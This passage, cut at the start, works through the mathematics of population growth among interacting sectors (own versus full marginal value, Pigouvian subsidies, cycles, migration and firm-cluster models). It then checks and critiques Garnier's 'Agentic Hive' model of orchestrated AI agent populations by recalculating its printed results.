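The power form is convenient, but with a positive exponent, sector j produces nothing when sector k is empty, and with a negative one, sector j's output grows without limit as sector k empties. A modeller who expects some sectors to die out can avoid both problems by using a factor that stays positive and finite, such as (1 + N_k)^(γ_jk).

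### Own and full marginal value

As before, the planner values sector j's output at w_j Y_j^s / s and pays c_j for each of its members. If we write v_j for w_j Y_j^s, total value is

W = Σ v_j / s − Σ c_j N_j

One more member of sector k raises N_k by the fraction 1/N_k and the value of sector k's output by η_k v_k/N_k. The own marginal value, which we now write as O_k, is therefore

O_k = η_k v_k / N_k − c_k

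The same newcomer changes every other sector's output by the fraction γ_jk/N_k, which is worth γ_jk v_j/N_k. Adding these effects gives the full marginal value, which is the derivative of W with respect to N_k:

V_k = O_k + Σ γ_jk v_j / N_k

The sum runs over all sectors j other than k. Without spillovers, the two values are equal. Both formulas hold for a fixed division of the resource and, by the envelope theorem, for the best division.

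Sector k's own marginal value includes the spillovers it receives, because v_k contains the factors from the other sectors, but it leaves out sector k's effects on those sectors. A sector that grows at its own marginal value therefore becomes too large if it harms the others and too small if it helps them.

Suppose two sectors help each other, with γ_12 = γ_21 = 0.4. Let s = 1/2, η = 1 and c = 1 for both, fix the division of the resource so that w_j K_j^(αs) = 1, and measure counts in hundreds. Then

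O_1 = N_1^(−0.5) N_2^(0.2) − 1

and O_2 has the same form with the sectors exchanged. Under own marginal value, the sectors settle at 100 members each, where W = 2. Under full marginal value, they settle at 307 each, where W = 2.63. Nobody in either sector has made a mistake in the first case. Each newcomer's benefit to the other sector simply doesn't count towards the growth of the newcomer's own sector.

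### Why full marginal value rules out cycles

Suppose every sector grows at its full marginal value, so that dN_j/dt = N_j V_j. Since V_j is the derivative of W with respect to N_j, the chain rule gives

dW/dt = Σ V_j dN_j/dt = Σ N_j V_j²

No term in this sum can be negative, and all of them are zero only at a rest point, so W rises until the population reaches one. W can't return to an earlier value, so cycles are impossible, as with symmetric payoffs in the third section. In the example, if the sectors start at 100 members each and switch to full marginal value, V is 0.4 in both and W at first rises at 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 per unit of time.

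The eigenvalues lead to the same conclusion near a rest point. When all sectors are present there, every V_j is zero, and the Jacobian has the entries

N_j × ∂²W/∂N_j ∂N_k

This is the product DS, where D is the diagonal matrix of the counts and S is the symmetric matrix of second derivatives of W. DS has the same eigenvalues as D^(1/2) S D^(1/2), which is symmetric and therefore has only real eigenvalues, so small disturbances grow or fade without oscillating. In the example, the eigenvalues at 307 members each are −0.30 and −0.87.

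The argument doesn't require symmetric spillovers. Even if the factory harms the fishery but not the reverse, one more factory worker changes V in the fishery by as much as one more fisher changes V in the factory, because both changes equal the same second derivative of W.

If the total N is held fixed, each sector's growth rate is V_j minus the population's average V. W then rises at a rate equal to N times the variance of V, much as mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance of fitness when each type's fitness is constant.

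The proof does not guarantee that the population reaches the best state. The population may move toward a local maximum of W that is not the highest, and W may have no maximum.

### A two-sector cycle under own marginal value

The climbing argument fails under own marginal value because O_j is generally not the derivative of any quantity that all sectors raise together. To see a cycle, let sector 2 help sector 1 while sector 1 harms sector 2:

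| Output of | effect of its own size (η) | effect of the other sector (γ) | cost per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector 1 | 2.4 | 1 | 3 |
| Sector 2 | 0.8 | −1 | 1 |

Let s = 1/2 again, and fix the division of the resource so that w_j K_j^(αs) = 1.25 in both sectors. The own marginal values are

O_1 = 3 N_1^(0.2) N_2^(0.5) − 3

O_2 = N_1^(−0.5) N_2^(−0.6) − 1

Both are zero when each sector has 100 members. The Jacobian there is

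| Change in the growth of | per extra member of sector 1 | per extra member of sector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sector 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Sector 2 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The diagonal entries add up to zero and the determinant is −0.36 + 0.75 = 0.39, so the eigenvalues are ±i√0.39, or about ±0.62i. Small disturbances oscillate with a period of about 10 units of time.

Sector 1 behaves like a predator and sector 2 like its prey. When sector 2 is large, sector 1 becomes more productive and grows. Its growth harms sector 2, which shrinks. Sector 1 then becomes less productive and shrinks too, which allows sector 2 to recover.

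Two sectors can oscillate under this rule only if their spillovers have opposite signs, because complex eigenvalues require the two off-diagonal entries to have opposite signs. This condition alone does not sustain the oscillation. If η_1 were 0.8 instead of 2.4, the eigenvalues would be −1.2 ± 0.62i, and a disturbance would almost vanish within one cycle. With two sectors and a fixed division, undamped oscillation also requires s η_j to be above 1 in at least one sector, so that each new member of that sector adds more value than the last. The weights and the resources affect the sectors' equilibrium sizes but not the eigenvalues.

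### Is the cycle stable?

When the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, we need a further calculation to tell whether paths approach a cycle, leave it, or simply go round. For two variables, the general test is the first focal value, a combination of the second and third derivatives at the rest point. *On global stability of the Lotka reactions with generalized mass-action kinetics* (2016) gives the formula. If the value is negative, a stable limit cycle appears as a parameter moves the real parts of the eigenvalues through zero. If it is positive, the cycle is unstable, and if it is zero, the test is inconclusive.

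In this example there is a shorter way. Let q_j be the ratio of benefit to cost for a new member of sector j, so that q_j = η_j v_j / (c_j N_j) and O_j = c_j (q_j − 1). The logarithm of q_j is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the counts, so differentiating it gives

dq_1/dt = q_1 [0.6 (q_1 − 1) + 0.5 (q_2 − 1)]

dq_2/dt = q_2 [−1.5 (q_1 − 1) − 0.6 (q_2 − 1)]

These are the Lotka–Volterra equations for two species, which have no limit cycles (see the third section). So two sectors with constant costs per head and a fixed division of the resource can't have a limit cycle under own marginal value.

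What the example has instead is a family of closed loops, as in rock–paper–scissors with equal wins and losses. Boros, Hofbauer and colleagues (2017), in *Planar S-systems*, study pairs of equations in which each rate is the difference of two power terms, and determine when the rest point is surrounded by closed loops. The example meets one of their conditions. Along each of its paths, the quantity

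N_2^(1.1)/1.1 + N_1^(−0.7)/2.1 − N_2^(0.6) N_1^(−0.2)/0.6

stays constant. A population that starts with 150 members in sector 1 and 100 in sector 2 swings between 62 and 181 members in sector 1 and between 71 and 132 in sector 2.

If sector 2 starts with 100 members, the two sectors' sizes follow a closed loop only when sector 1 starts with about 23 to 1,400 members. Outside this range, sector 1 eventually grows without limit, because its valued output rises faster than its size.

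The closed loops also depend on exact parameter values. With η_1 = 2.3 the population spirals in to the rest point, and with η_1 = 2.5 it spirals outwards without approaching any loop. The real parts of the eigenvalues cross zero between these values, but there is no stable limit cycle on either side of the crossing.

Limit cycles can appear once we relax the assumptions. With three sectors, the ratios q_j follow the Lotka–Volterra equations for three species, which are equivalent to the replicator dynamics of a game with four types and can have limit cycles. Two sectors are enough if the loss per head changes with the counts, and Boros and colleagues construct a pair of equations with two limit cycles. The model also no longer follows the two-species equations if a planner keeps re-dividing the resource or if there is a spillover factor such as (1 + N_k)^(γ_jk). In these cases, the first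 focal value is the natural test for limit cycles.

### A subsidy that closes the gap

The rest point under own marginal value generally does not maximize W. In the cycling example, with 100 members in each sector, full marginal value is −1.25 in sector 1 and +1.25 in sector 2, so W would rise if sector 1 shrank and sector 2 grew.

A planner can close the gap by paying each member of sector k a subsidy equal to the value of its effects on the other sectors:

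τ_k = Σ γ_jk v_j / N_k

The sum again runs over all sectors j other than k. Since O_k + τ_k = V_k, each sector then grows at its full marginal value. A negative τ_k is a tax. Economists call such taxes and subsidies Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou. In the cycling example, members of sector 2 would at first receive 1.25 each and members of sector 1 would pay 1.25 each. In the mutual-help example, the subsidy at the best state is 0.286 per head, or 29% of the cost of a member.

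The planner can recalculate the subsidy continuously or fix it at its value in the best state. Both methods lead the sectors that help each other to 307 members, but they are not equivalent in general. A fixed subsidy only changes the cost c_k to c_k − τ_k, so the sectors still follow the own-value equations and can still oscillate. Only a subsidy that follows the current counts ensures that changes in those counts always raise W, which rules out cycles.

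The economist William Sandholm proposed continuously updated charges for populations of fixed size. *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2018) explains that these charges make the total payoff rise along every path. It adds that people reach the social optimum from any starting point if the total payoff is concave, which means it has a single peak and no flat spots below it.

Without concavity, people may settle on a different outcome. *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes* (2021) simulates 1,000 passengers who take turns choosing between a shared service and an alternative. With the Pigouvian tax in place, there are three equilibria, at shares of 6%, 12% and 100%. The passengers always settled quickly, but sometimes at an expensive equilibrium, even when they had started elsewhere.

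The planner may also lack the necessary information. In the traffic model of *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (Fujishima, 2025), drivers value their time differently. The correct toll on a road then depends on how many drivers of each kind use it, but the planner sees only the total traffic. Even a planner who saw everything and charged the exact current cost of congestion could not guarantee the optimum, because total welfare in this model is not concave and drivers can get stuck at a worse state.

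Fujishima instead sets tolls as if the drivers on each road were already mixed in the best proportions. The tolls are wrong at first and become correct as drivers adjust. For two kinds of drivers and a simple road network, Fujishima proves that all paths of the replicator equation then converge to the optimum. Tolls that are correct at every moment are therefore not always better than tolls that become correct only in the end.

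The cycling example has a deeper problem, because its W has no maximum. Under full marginal value, sector 1 shrinks from 100 members to none in about half a unit of time, while W grows without limit. This comes from the flaw in the power form described above, which makes sector 2's output grow to infinity as the sector that harms it disappears. The planner's rule works as intended, but the output formula is not credible when sector 1's count is near zero. Before using a subsidy to steer a population, a modeller should check that W has a peak at counts where the formula still makes sense.

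### Workers who move between regions

Economists have studied spillovers of this kind most closely in models of where people live and work. In Krugman's core–periphery model, two regions each have farmers, who can't move, and manufacturing workers, who can. Workers move between regions according to the replicator equation, with the real wage as fitness.

A worker who arrives in a region benefits the others there in two ways. More firms can operate locally, so people pay transport costs on fewer goods and the cost of living falls. The worker's spending also lets local firms pay higher wages. Farmers counteract this concentration, because firms save on transport by locating near the farmers of the emptier region. Workers respond only to the wage they would earn, so their movement corresponds to own marginal value.

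Currie and Kubin (2003), in *Chaos in the Core-Periphery Model*, describe the outcomes for one set of parameters, in which people spend 40% of their income on manufactured goods. Let T be the number of units that a firm must ship for one unit to arrive in the other region:

| Transport cost T | Stable outcomes in continuous time |
|---|---|
| below 1.63 | all manufacturing in one region |
| 1.63 to 1.81 | all manufacturing in one region, or an equal split |
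| above 1.81 | an equal split |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on the starting shares. Cycles are impossible in continuous time, even though workers ignore their effects on others, because with two regions and a fixed workforce the only variable is region 1's share. To cycle, that share would have to both rise and fall through the same value, but the equation allows only one direction at each value.

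This no longer holds if workers move in steps, once per period. Currie and Kubin set T = 2, where the continuous model always leads to an equal split if both regions start with some workers. When workers move in steps, the equal split is stable only up to a migration speed of 0.219 in their units. At a speed of 0.3, region 1's share alternates between 34% and 66%. Faster migration leads to longer cycles and then chaos, and above about 0.62 all workers end up in one region. They stay there even though a worker who left would earn more, because in this model nobody moves to a region that has no manufacturing.

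These results require workers to respond strongly to wages. At a speed of 0.219, a 1% wage gap near the equal split moves about 5% of all manufacturing workers in one period. This may be reasonable if a period lasts many years, but then it is less plausible that everyone moves at once. The cycles come from the time step, and the spillovers alone would not produce them.

In Krugman's model, firms adjust instantly to wherever the workers are. Ohtake (2025), in *City formation by dual migration of firms and workers*, lets firms move gradually too. Workers follow real wages and firms follow real profits, each by its own replicator equation and at its own speed. Profit per firm in a region is proportional to

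real wage × (workers in the region) / (firms in the region)

Firms therefore gain from having many workers nearby. Workers gain from having many firms, which compete for their labour and offer more local goods. If regions lie evenly around a circle, an even spread of firms and workers can be unstable. Both then gather in the same few cities, with fewer cities when transport costs are lower.

### Firms that enter and leave a market

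In the models of migration, people and firms change places but not numbers. Bischi, Dawid and Kopel (2003), in *Spillover effects and the evolution of firm clusters*, study two equally large groups of firms, for instance from two countries, in which each firm can either produce for a market or do something else. Let x_1 and x_2 be the fractions of each group that are in the market. The profit of a firm from group i is

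P − B(x_1 + x_2) − C/(1 + β_i x_i)

The second term lowers the price as more firms produce, so each group harms the other. The last term is the firm's cost, which falls as more firms from its own group join, because they learn from each other. β_i measures the strength of this spillover. Each period, firms compare their profit with that of another firm in their group and may copy its choice.

In the authors' numerical example, P = 300, B = 100, C = 190, and a firm outside the market earns 32 on average. If the spillovers are equally strong in both groups and firms switch slowly, the outcomes are:

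| Strength of spillovers β | Outcome |
|---|---|
| below 0.13 | the group that starts larger stays, but only part of it |
| 0.13 to 1.21 | the group that starts larger enters completely, and the other leaves |
| above 1.21 | the same takeover, or the larger group enters completely and part of the other stays |

Stronger spillovers thus first concentrate the market and then allow both groups to stay in it. At β = 1.5, the smaller group can settle with 84% of its firms in the market, but only if more than 17.5% of them remain once the larger group has entered completely. If the smaller group survives, the price falls, and each firm in the larger group earns 40 instead of the 124 it would earn without the smaller group. Because each group's growth lowers its own costs, the two groups can never both settle with only some of their firms in the market.

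A small difference between the groups can have a large effect. Suppose β_2 is 1. Once β_1 passes 1.21, group 1 can keep some firms in the market from many starting points at which group 2 would previously have driven it out. Once β_1 passes 1.37, group 1 takes over completely from many of the same points. Group 2 still wins if it starts far enough ahead, however large β_1 becomes.

When firms switch quickly, they overshoot. Too many may leave at once, so that the rest lose the spillovers from those firms and leave too. The starting points that lead to each outcome then form scattered, separate regions, and a group may do worse in the long run by starting with more firms in the market. As in Currie and Kubin's model, this depends on firms making decisions in discrete time steps. Bischi and colleagues defend the assumption with the example of internet businesses, which entered the market in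 large numbers and later left together.

### Spillovers through prices

Sectors can also affect each other through what they buy. *A combined Classical – Evolutionary model* (Rainer, 2013) describes an economy in which each sector makes one good by several competing processes. A process that costs less than the sector's average earns extra profit, invests it, and gains market share according to the replicator equation.

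If one sector adopts a better process, its good becomes cheaper for every sector that uses it. This can change which process wins in those sectors. In one of Rainer's examples, a new process in sector 2 depends on inputs from sector 1 and at first loses market share. As a better process spreads in sector 1, those inputs become cheaper, and the new process in sector 2 recovers and finally takes over, even though its own technology has not changed.

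A sector's total output can shrink while a better process spreads in it, because the old process makes losses and contracts, and the new one is at first too small to offset the decline.

### Fixed and free totals

The models differ in what they hold constant:

| Model | Fixed | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Core–periphery model | total number of workers | each region's share of them |
| Ohtake | total numbers of workers and of firms | each region's share of both |
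| Bischi and colleagues | size of each group of firms | number of firms in the market |
| Rainer | number of competing processes | their market shares and each sector's output |
| Sectors with own or full marginal value | total resource | the count of every sector |

A fixed total can hide the effect of spillovers. In the example of two sectors that help each other, suppose the total is fixed at 200. Both growth rules then lead to 100 members in each sector, so comparing only the shares would suggest that it makes no difference whether a rule counts newcomers' effects on the other sector. If the total can change, growth by own marginal value leads to a total of 200 members and growth by full marginal value leads to 614, with equal shares in both cases.

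Sectors with spillovers pass the closure test if all costs are equal and the sum of η_j and the exponents in row j of the spillover matrix is the same for every sector. The shares then have a closed equation, and we can leave out the total. This sum is 1.4 for both of the sectors that help each other, so their shares follow the same path whatever the total. In the cycling example, the sums are 3.4 and −0.2 and the costs differ. With the same shares, sector 1 can then grow at one total and decline at another, so a modeller has to follow both counts.

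## Checking a published model: the Agentic Hive

The Agentic Hive is Garnier's model of AI agents that multiply and die out. It combines the best division of resources with spillovers in power form. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. Many systems run several agents as a team, and designers usually fix their number and roles in advance. Garnier wants a theory of when to add or remove agents, and of which kind. The model's formulas are simple enough that we can recalculate most of its printed results by hand.

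### The model

Agents belong to families, such as perception, reasoning and generation, which are the model's sectors. An orchestrator, the program that coordinates them, divides resources such as processors and memory among the families. Family j produces

Y_j = A_j F_j N_j^(η_j) × Π N_k^(γ_jk)

where A_j is a productivity constant and F_j combines the resources the family receives. Doubling all of those resources doubles F_j. The orchestrator chooses the division that maximizes total value,

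W = Σ w_j u(Y_j) − Σ c_j N_j

The function u(Y) is either Y^s/s, as in the previous two sections, or ln Y. Each family then grows according to dN_j/dt = V_j N_j.

Garnier calls a state a Hive Equilibrium if the division of resources is optimal, the agents' total cost is within a budget B, and V_j is zero for every family with members and zero or negative for every empty family. Garnier also describes unspecialized "stem" agents that copy themselves or join a family, but the growth equation has no term for them.

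### The claims

Garnier presents these results as theorems:

- **Existence.** At least one Hive Equilibrium exists.
- **Efficiency.** If spillovers are weak and each family has decreasing returns (η_j below 1), no feasible state has a higher W than a Hive Equilibrium. Under the same conditions, W rises until the population reaches one.
- **Several equilibria.** If two families help each other and one has η_j of at least 1, two or more equilibria can coexist, and the starting numbers decide which one the population reaches.
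- **Responses to change.** If the supply of a resource grows by 1%, the family that uses it most intensively grows by more than 1%, and some other family may shrink. If a family's weight w_j rises by 1%, the shadow price of its main resource rises by more than 1%.
- **Cycles.** As a spillover becomes stronger, the equilibrium can lose its stability and give way to a limit cycle.

Another theorem gives conditions for stability. Numerical examples with three and five families appear to confirm the results, and a diagram shows which parameter values produce one equilibrium, several equilibria, cycles, or instability.

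### One symbol for two growth rates

Garnier defines V_j as the derivative of maximized W with respect to N_j, which is the full marginal value. The formula printed for it is

V_j = w_j u′(Y_j) ∂Y_j/∂N_j − c_j

This is the own marginal value. Garnier justifies the step with the envelope theorem, but that theorem covers only the re-division of resources after an agent arrives, not the agent's direct effects on other families.

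The theorems need different versions of V_j. The proof that W always rises uses dW/dt = Σ V_j² N_j, which holds only if V_j is the full marginal value. The efficiency proof also needs the full marginal value, because it assumes that the derivative of W is zero in every active family. But the previous section showed that cycles are impossible under full marginal value, so the theorem on cycles needs the printed formula.

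Garnier tries to reconcile the results by suggesting that oscillations can appear once spillovers are no longer weak. But the equation for dW/dt holds for spillovers of any strength, and it rules out cycles.

The proposed tax on harmful spillovers has a related problem. Garnier sets it at −Σ γ_kj ∂W/∂N_k, summed over the other families k. By definition, every active family has ∂W/∂N_k = 0 at a Hive Equilibrium, so the tax is zero at any such equilibrium where all families are active. A tax that corrects the printed growth rule must depend on the value of the affected output, as the subsidy τ_k in the previous section does.

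### Recalculating the examples

According to Garnier, all the computations use logarithmic value. Output then cancels from the own marginal value, as in the section on dividing resources, and the printed growth rule becomes

dN_j/dt = w_j η_j − c_j N_j

Neither the spillovers nor the resources appear in this equation. Each family approaches w_j η_j / c_j from any starting point, and the distance shrinks in proportion to e^(−c_j t). Full marginal value adds only a constant:

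dN_k/dt = w_k η_k + Σ w_j γ_jk − c_k N_k

The sum runs over all families j other than k. Spillovers now affect family sizes, but there is still only one rest point as long as the constant part is positive for every family.

In the three-family baseline, the weights are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, every η is 0.7, every cost is 1, and every spillover exponent is 0.05. Perception therefore settles at 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 under the printed formula. Full marginal value adds 0.05 × (0.40 + 0.25) = 0.0325, which gives 0.2775. The same steps for the other examples give:

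| Example | Printed equilibria | Own marginal value | Full marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three families, baseline | (4.2, 5.1, 3.7) | (0.245, 0.28, 0.175) | (0.2775, 0.31, 0.2125) |
| Three families, η_1 = 1.3 and stronger spillovers | (6.1, 5.8, 1.4) and (2.3, 4.9, 5.2) | (0.455, 0.28, 0.175) | (0.6275, 0.4325, 0.2125) |
| Two families, from the appendix | (2.1, 3.8) and (4.7, 1.9) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.75, 0.55) |
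| Five families | (5.1, 7.3, 6.2, 4.8, 3.6) | (0.14, 0.21, 0.175, 0.105, 0.07) | (0.156, 0.224, 0.19, 0.122, 0.088) |

The printed formula gives V_1 = 0.245/4.2 − 1 = −0.94 at the printed baseline equilibrium, so perception would shrink at 94% per unit of time, and the other two families at about the same rate. Counting agents in a different unit can't explain the gap, because the proportions between the families differ too.

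A total of 0.7 agents is also not a workable team. The total is this small because the weights add up to 1 and each agent costs 1. At a cost of 0.01 per agent, the same equations would give 70 agents.

The examples presented as having two equilibria have only one under either growth rule. With logarithmic value, the value of another unit of output falls as fast as output rises, so the family's growth rate falls with its size whatever η_1 is. Garnier's argument that V_1 rises with N_1 while the family is small, if η_1 is above 1, would hold if each unit of output added the same value.

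The cycle disappears as well. Garnier reports that it begins when γ_21, the effect of perception on reasoning, falls to about −0.42, and that its period is about 8.3 at −0.5. In the recalculated equations, all three eigenvalues are −1 at every value of γ_21, so nothing oscillates. In the appendix, Garnier promises explicit parameter values for a two-family cycle but gives none. The argument there is also inconsistent, since it takes both diagonal entries of the Jacobian to be negative and then requires their sum to pass through zero.

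In the five-family example, Garnier raises the supply of graphics processors (GPUs) by 50% and reports that the generation family grows by 58% while the monitoring family shrinks by 11%. If value is logarithmic, no family's size changes, whichever growth rule we use.

### Would another value function explain the numbers?

One might suspect that the computations used some other value function and that the text simply names the wrong one. We can test this without knowing which function it was. Write v_j for w_j u′(Y_j) Y_j. Since doubling a family's resources doubles its output, the best division makes v_j equal to the family's resources valued at their shadow prices. Adding up the families gives

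Σ λ_m R_m = Σ v_j

where λ_m is the shadow price of resource m and R_m is its supply. At a rest point of the printed growth rule, v_j = c_j N_j / η_j. The shadow prices and the populations must therefore satisfy

Σ λ_m R_m = Σ c_j N_j / η_j

for any function u. In the baseline, the supplies are 10 and 8 and the printed shadow prices are 0.31 and 0.42, so the left side is 6.46. The printed populations add up to 13, so the right side is 13/0.7 = 18.6. Under full marginal value it would be 13/0.8 = 16.3. The five-family example fails too, with 15.8 on the left and 38.6 or 34.6 on the right.

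No value function can therefore produce both the printed populations and the printed prices. With logarithmic value, both sides should equal 1, and the baseline shadow prices should be about 0.049 and 0.064. Garnier promises to release the code on publication, but the formulas alone show that the numbers don't fit the model.

In the example of a changed weight, Garnier raises the weight on verification from 0.15 to 0.25 and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The shadow price of input–output bandwidth then rises by 32%. Under the theorem, the price should rise by a larger percentage than the weight, which rises by 67%, or by 52% after rescaling. The text also calls verification the most bandwidth-intensive family, but under the paper's parameters, monitoring is.

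### Conditions missing from the theorems

Even with the full marginal value, some of the theorems need further conditions. The existence theorem can fail if the budget is small. In the baseline, the only rest point requires a budget of 0.7 under the printed formula and 0.8 under full marginal value. If B were 0.5, both states would exceed the budget, and no Hive Equilibrium would exist. To avoid this, the proof moves the population back within the budget whenever it would leave. The result can be a state at the budget limit where the families would still grow without that limit. Such a state doesn't meet the definition of a Hive Equilibrium, because the growth equation has no budget term to stop the growth.

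The efficiency theorem requires weak spillovers, which Garnier defines by comparing the exponents in each row of the spillover matrix with a bound. This test leaves out the weights. Suppose that two families have weights of 0.95 and 0.05 and η = 0.5, and that the only spillover is γ_12 = −0.1, so family 2 slightly harms family 1. The bound is 0.33, so the test counts the spillover as weak. But with logarithmic value, the terms in W that contain N_2 are

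(0.05 × 0.5 − 0.95 × 0.1) ln N_2 − c_2 N_2 = −0.07 ln N_2 − c_2 N_2

and W grows without limit as family 2 disappears. The condition should instead be that w_k η_k + Σ w_j γ_jk is positive for every family k. W then has a single peak.

The baseline meets this condition, but a population that follows the printed growth rule still does not settle at the peak. If it starts at the best state, (0.2775, 0.31, 0.2125), it shrinks to (0.245, 0.28, 0.175) and W falls by 0.007. In the two-family example, where spillovers are stronger, W falls by 0.043.

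The diagram of regions also conflicts with a theorem. It shows several equilibria coexisting in a region where every η_j is below about 0.98, but the theorem assumes that at least one η_j is 1 or more.

### In what sense the model generalizes the replicator equation

Garnier describes the growth equation as a generalization of the replicator equation to absolute populations. The replicator equation follows from the growth equation, with V_j as the fitness, but the first section showed that it follows from any law for the counts. Taylor and Jonker already kept the total population alongside the shares, and fitness already depends on absolute numbers in the Lotka–Volterra equations, so neither feature is new.

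One remark in the paper contrasts the model with a classical equation whose fitness is exogenous, meaning fixed from outside. A later passage describes classical fitness as dependent on the shares, which is correct for evolutionary games. The Hive differs in where its fitness comes from. An orchestrator divides several resources, and an agent's value depends on that division. The model is therefore a particular choice of fitness function and cannot use an arbitrary payoff matrix such as the hawk–dove table.

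With logarithmic value, even the resemblance to selection is misleading. In dN_j/dt = w_j η_j − c_j N_j, new agents arrive at a constant rate regardless of the family's size, and each agent leaves at rate c_j. An empty family starts to refill at once, which replicator dynamics does not allow, so the equation fits the replicator form only while every count is positive.

### Repairing the model

A repaired model would need a single growth rule, and would therefore have to give up either the cycles or the efficiency result.

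Garnier takes the cycle result from economic growth theory, which separates the two kinds of value. In *Local Indeterminacy in Continuous-Time Models*, Garnier, Nishimura and Venditti (2012) distinguish the returns that firms see from the returns to society. One of their results requires that including spillovers reverse which sector uses more capital per worker.

Cycles do occur in that theory. *Intersectoral externalities and indeterminacy* (Nishimura and Venditti, 2002) finds that they can arise in an economy with two sectors that help each other when people value the future less. But people in such models plan ahead, unlike the agents in the Hive. This difference also affects the meaning of "indeterminacy". In growth theory, it means that many equilibrium paths can start from the same state, depending on what people expect. In the Hive, the starting numbers determine the whole path, so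 the word can refer only to the coexistence of several equilibria.

The repaired model also needs a value function that isn't logarithmic. If we keep the parameters of the two-family example and the printed growth rule but set s = 1/2, the families settle at 0.51 and 0.36. Doubling the resource from 10 to 20 raises these sizes to 0.99 and 0.54. The resource now affects family sizes, but the larger family grows by only 94%, while the theorem predicts more than 100%. There is still only one rest point with both families present.

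With s = 2/3 and a resource of 20, there are two equilibria with both families present. The one at (5.5, 0.63) is stable. The one at (0.016, 0.19) is unstable and lies on the boundary between starting points that lead to the stable state and those from which both families die out. The model can therefore have several equilibria, but these two are not the pair of stable team structures that Garnier describes. The two stable outcomes in the section on dividing resources don't match that description either, because one family takes over completely in each.

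The analysis of cycles would also have to be redone, including the first focal value. The companion paper, *A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems* (Garnier, 2026), doesn't supply the missing growth rule. Its model has a fixed set of agents and leaves their entry and exit as an open question.

### What data could test it

Garnier states that the Hive is purely theoretical and that someone still has to estimate η_j, γ_jk and ρ_j (how easily one resource can replace another) from real systems. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes an existing system with a changing population of agents. Agents that contribute to successful work accumulate wealth, survive and produce mutated versions of themselves, while ineffective agents disappear and new ones replace them. Testing the Hive would require counts of each kind of agent over time and the resources each kind received.

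An experimenter could then change only the supply of one resource. If the families' sizes changed, logarithmic value with the printed growth rule would be wrong for that system. To measure spillovers, the experimenter could add agents to one family, hold the others' numbers and resources fixed, and record the others' output. Comparing each family's growth with its own marginal value and with its full marginal value would show which rule, if either, the system follows. This test works only if the two values differ noticeably. In the baseline, they give equilibrium sizes for perception of 0.245 and 0.2775, a gap of 13%, which random births and deaths could easily hide in a team of a few dozen agents.
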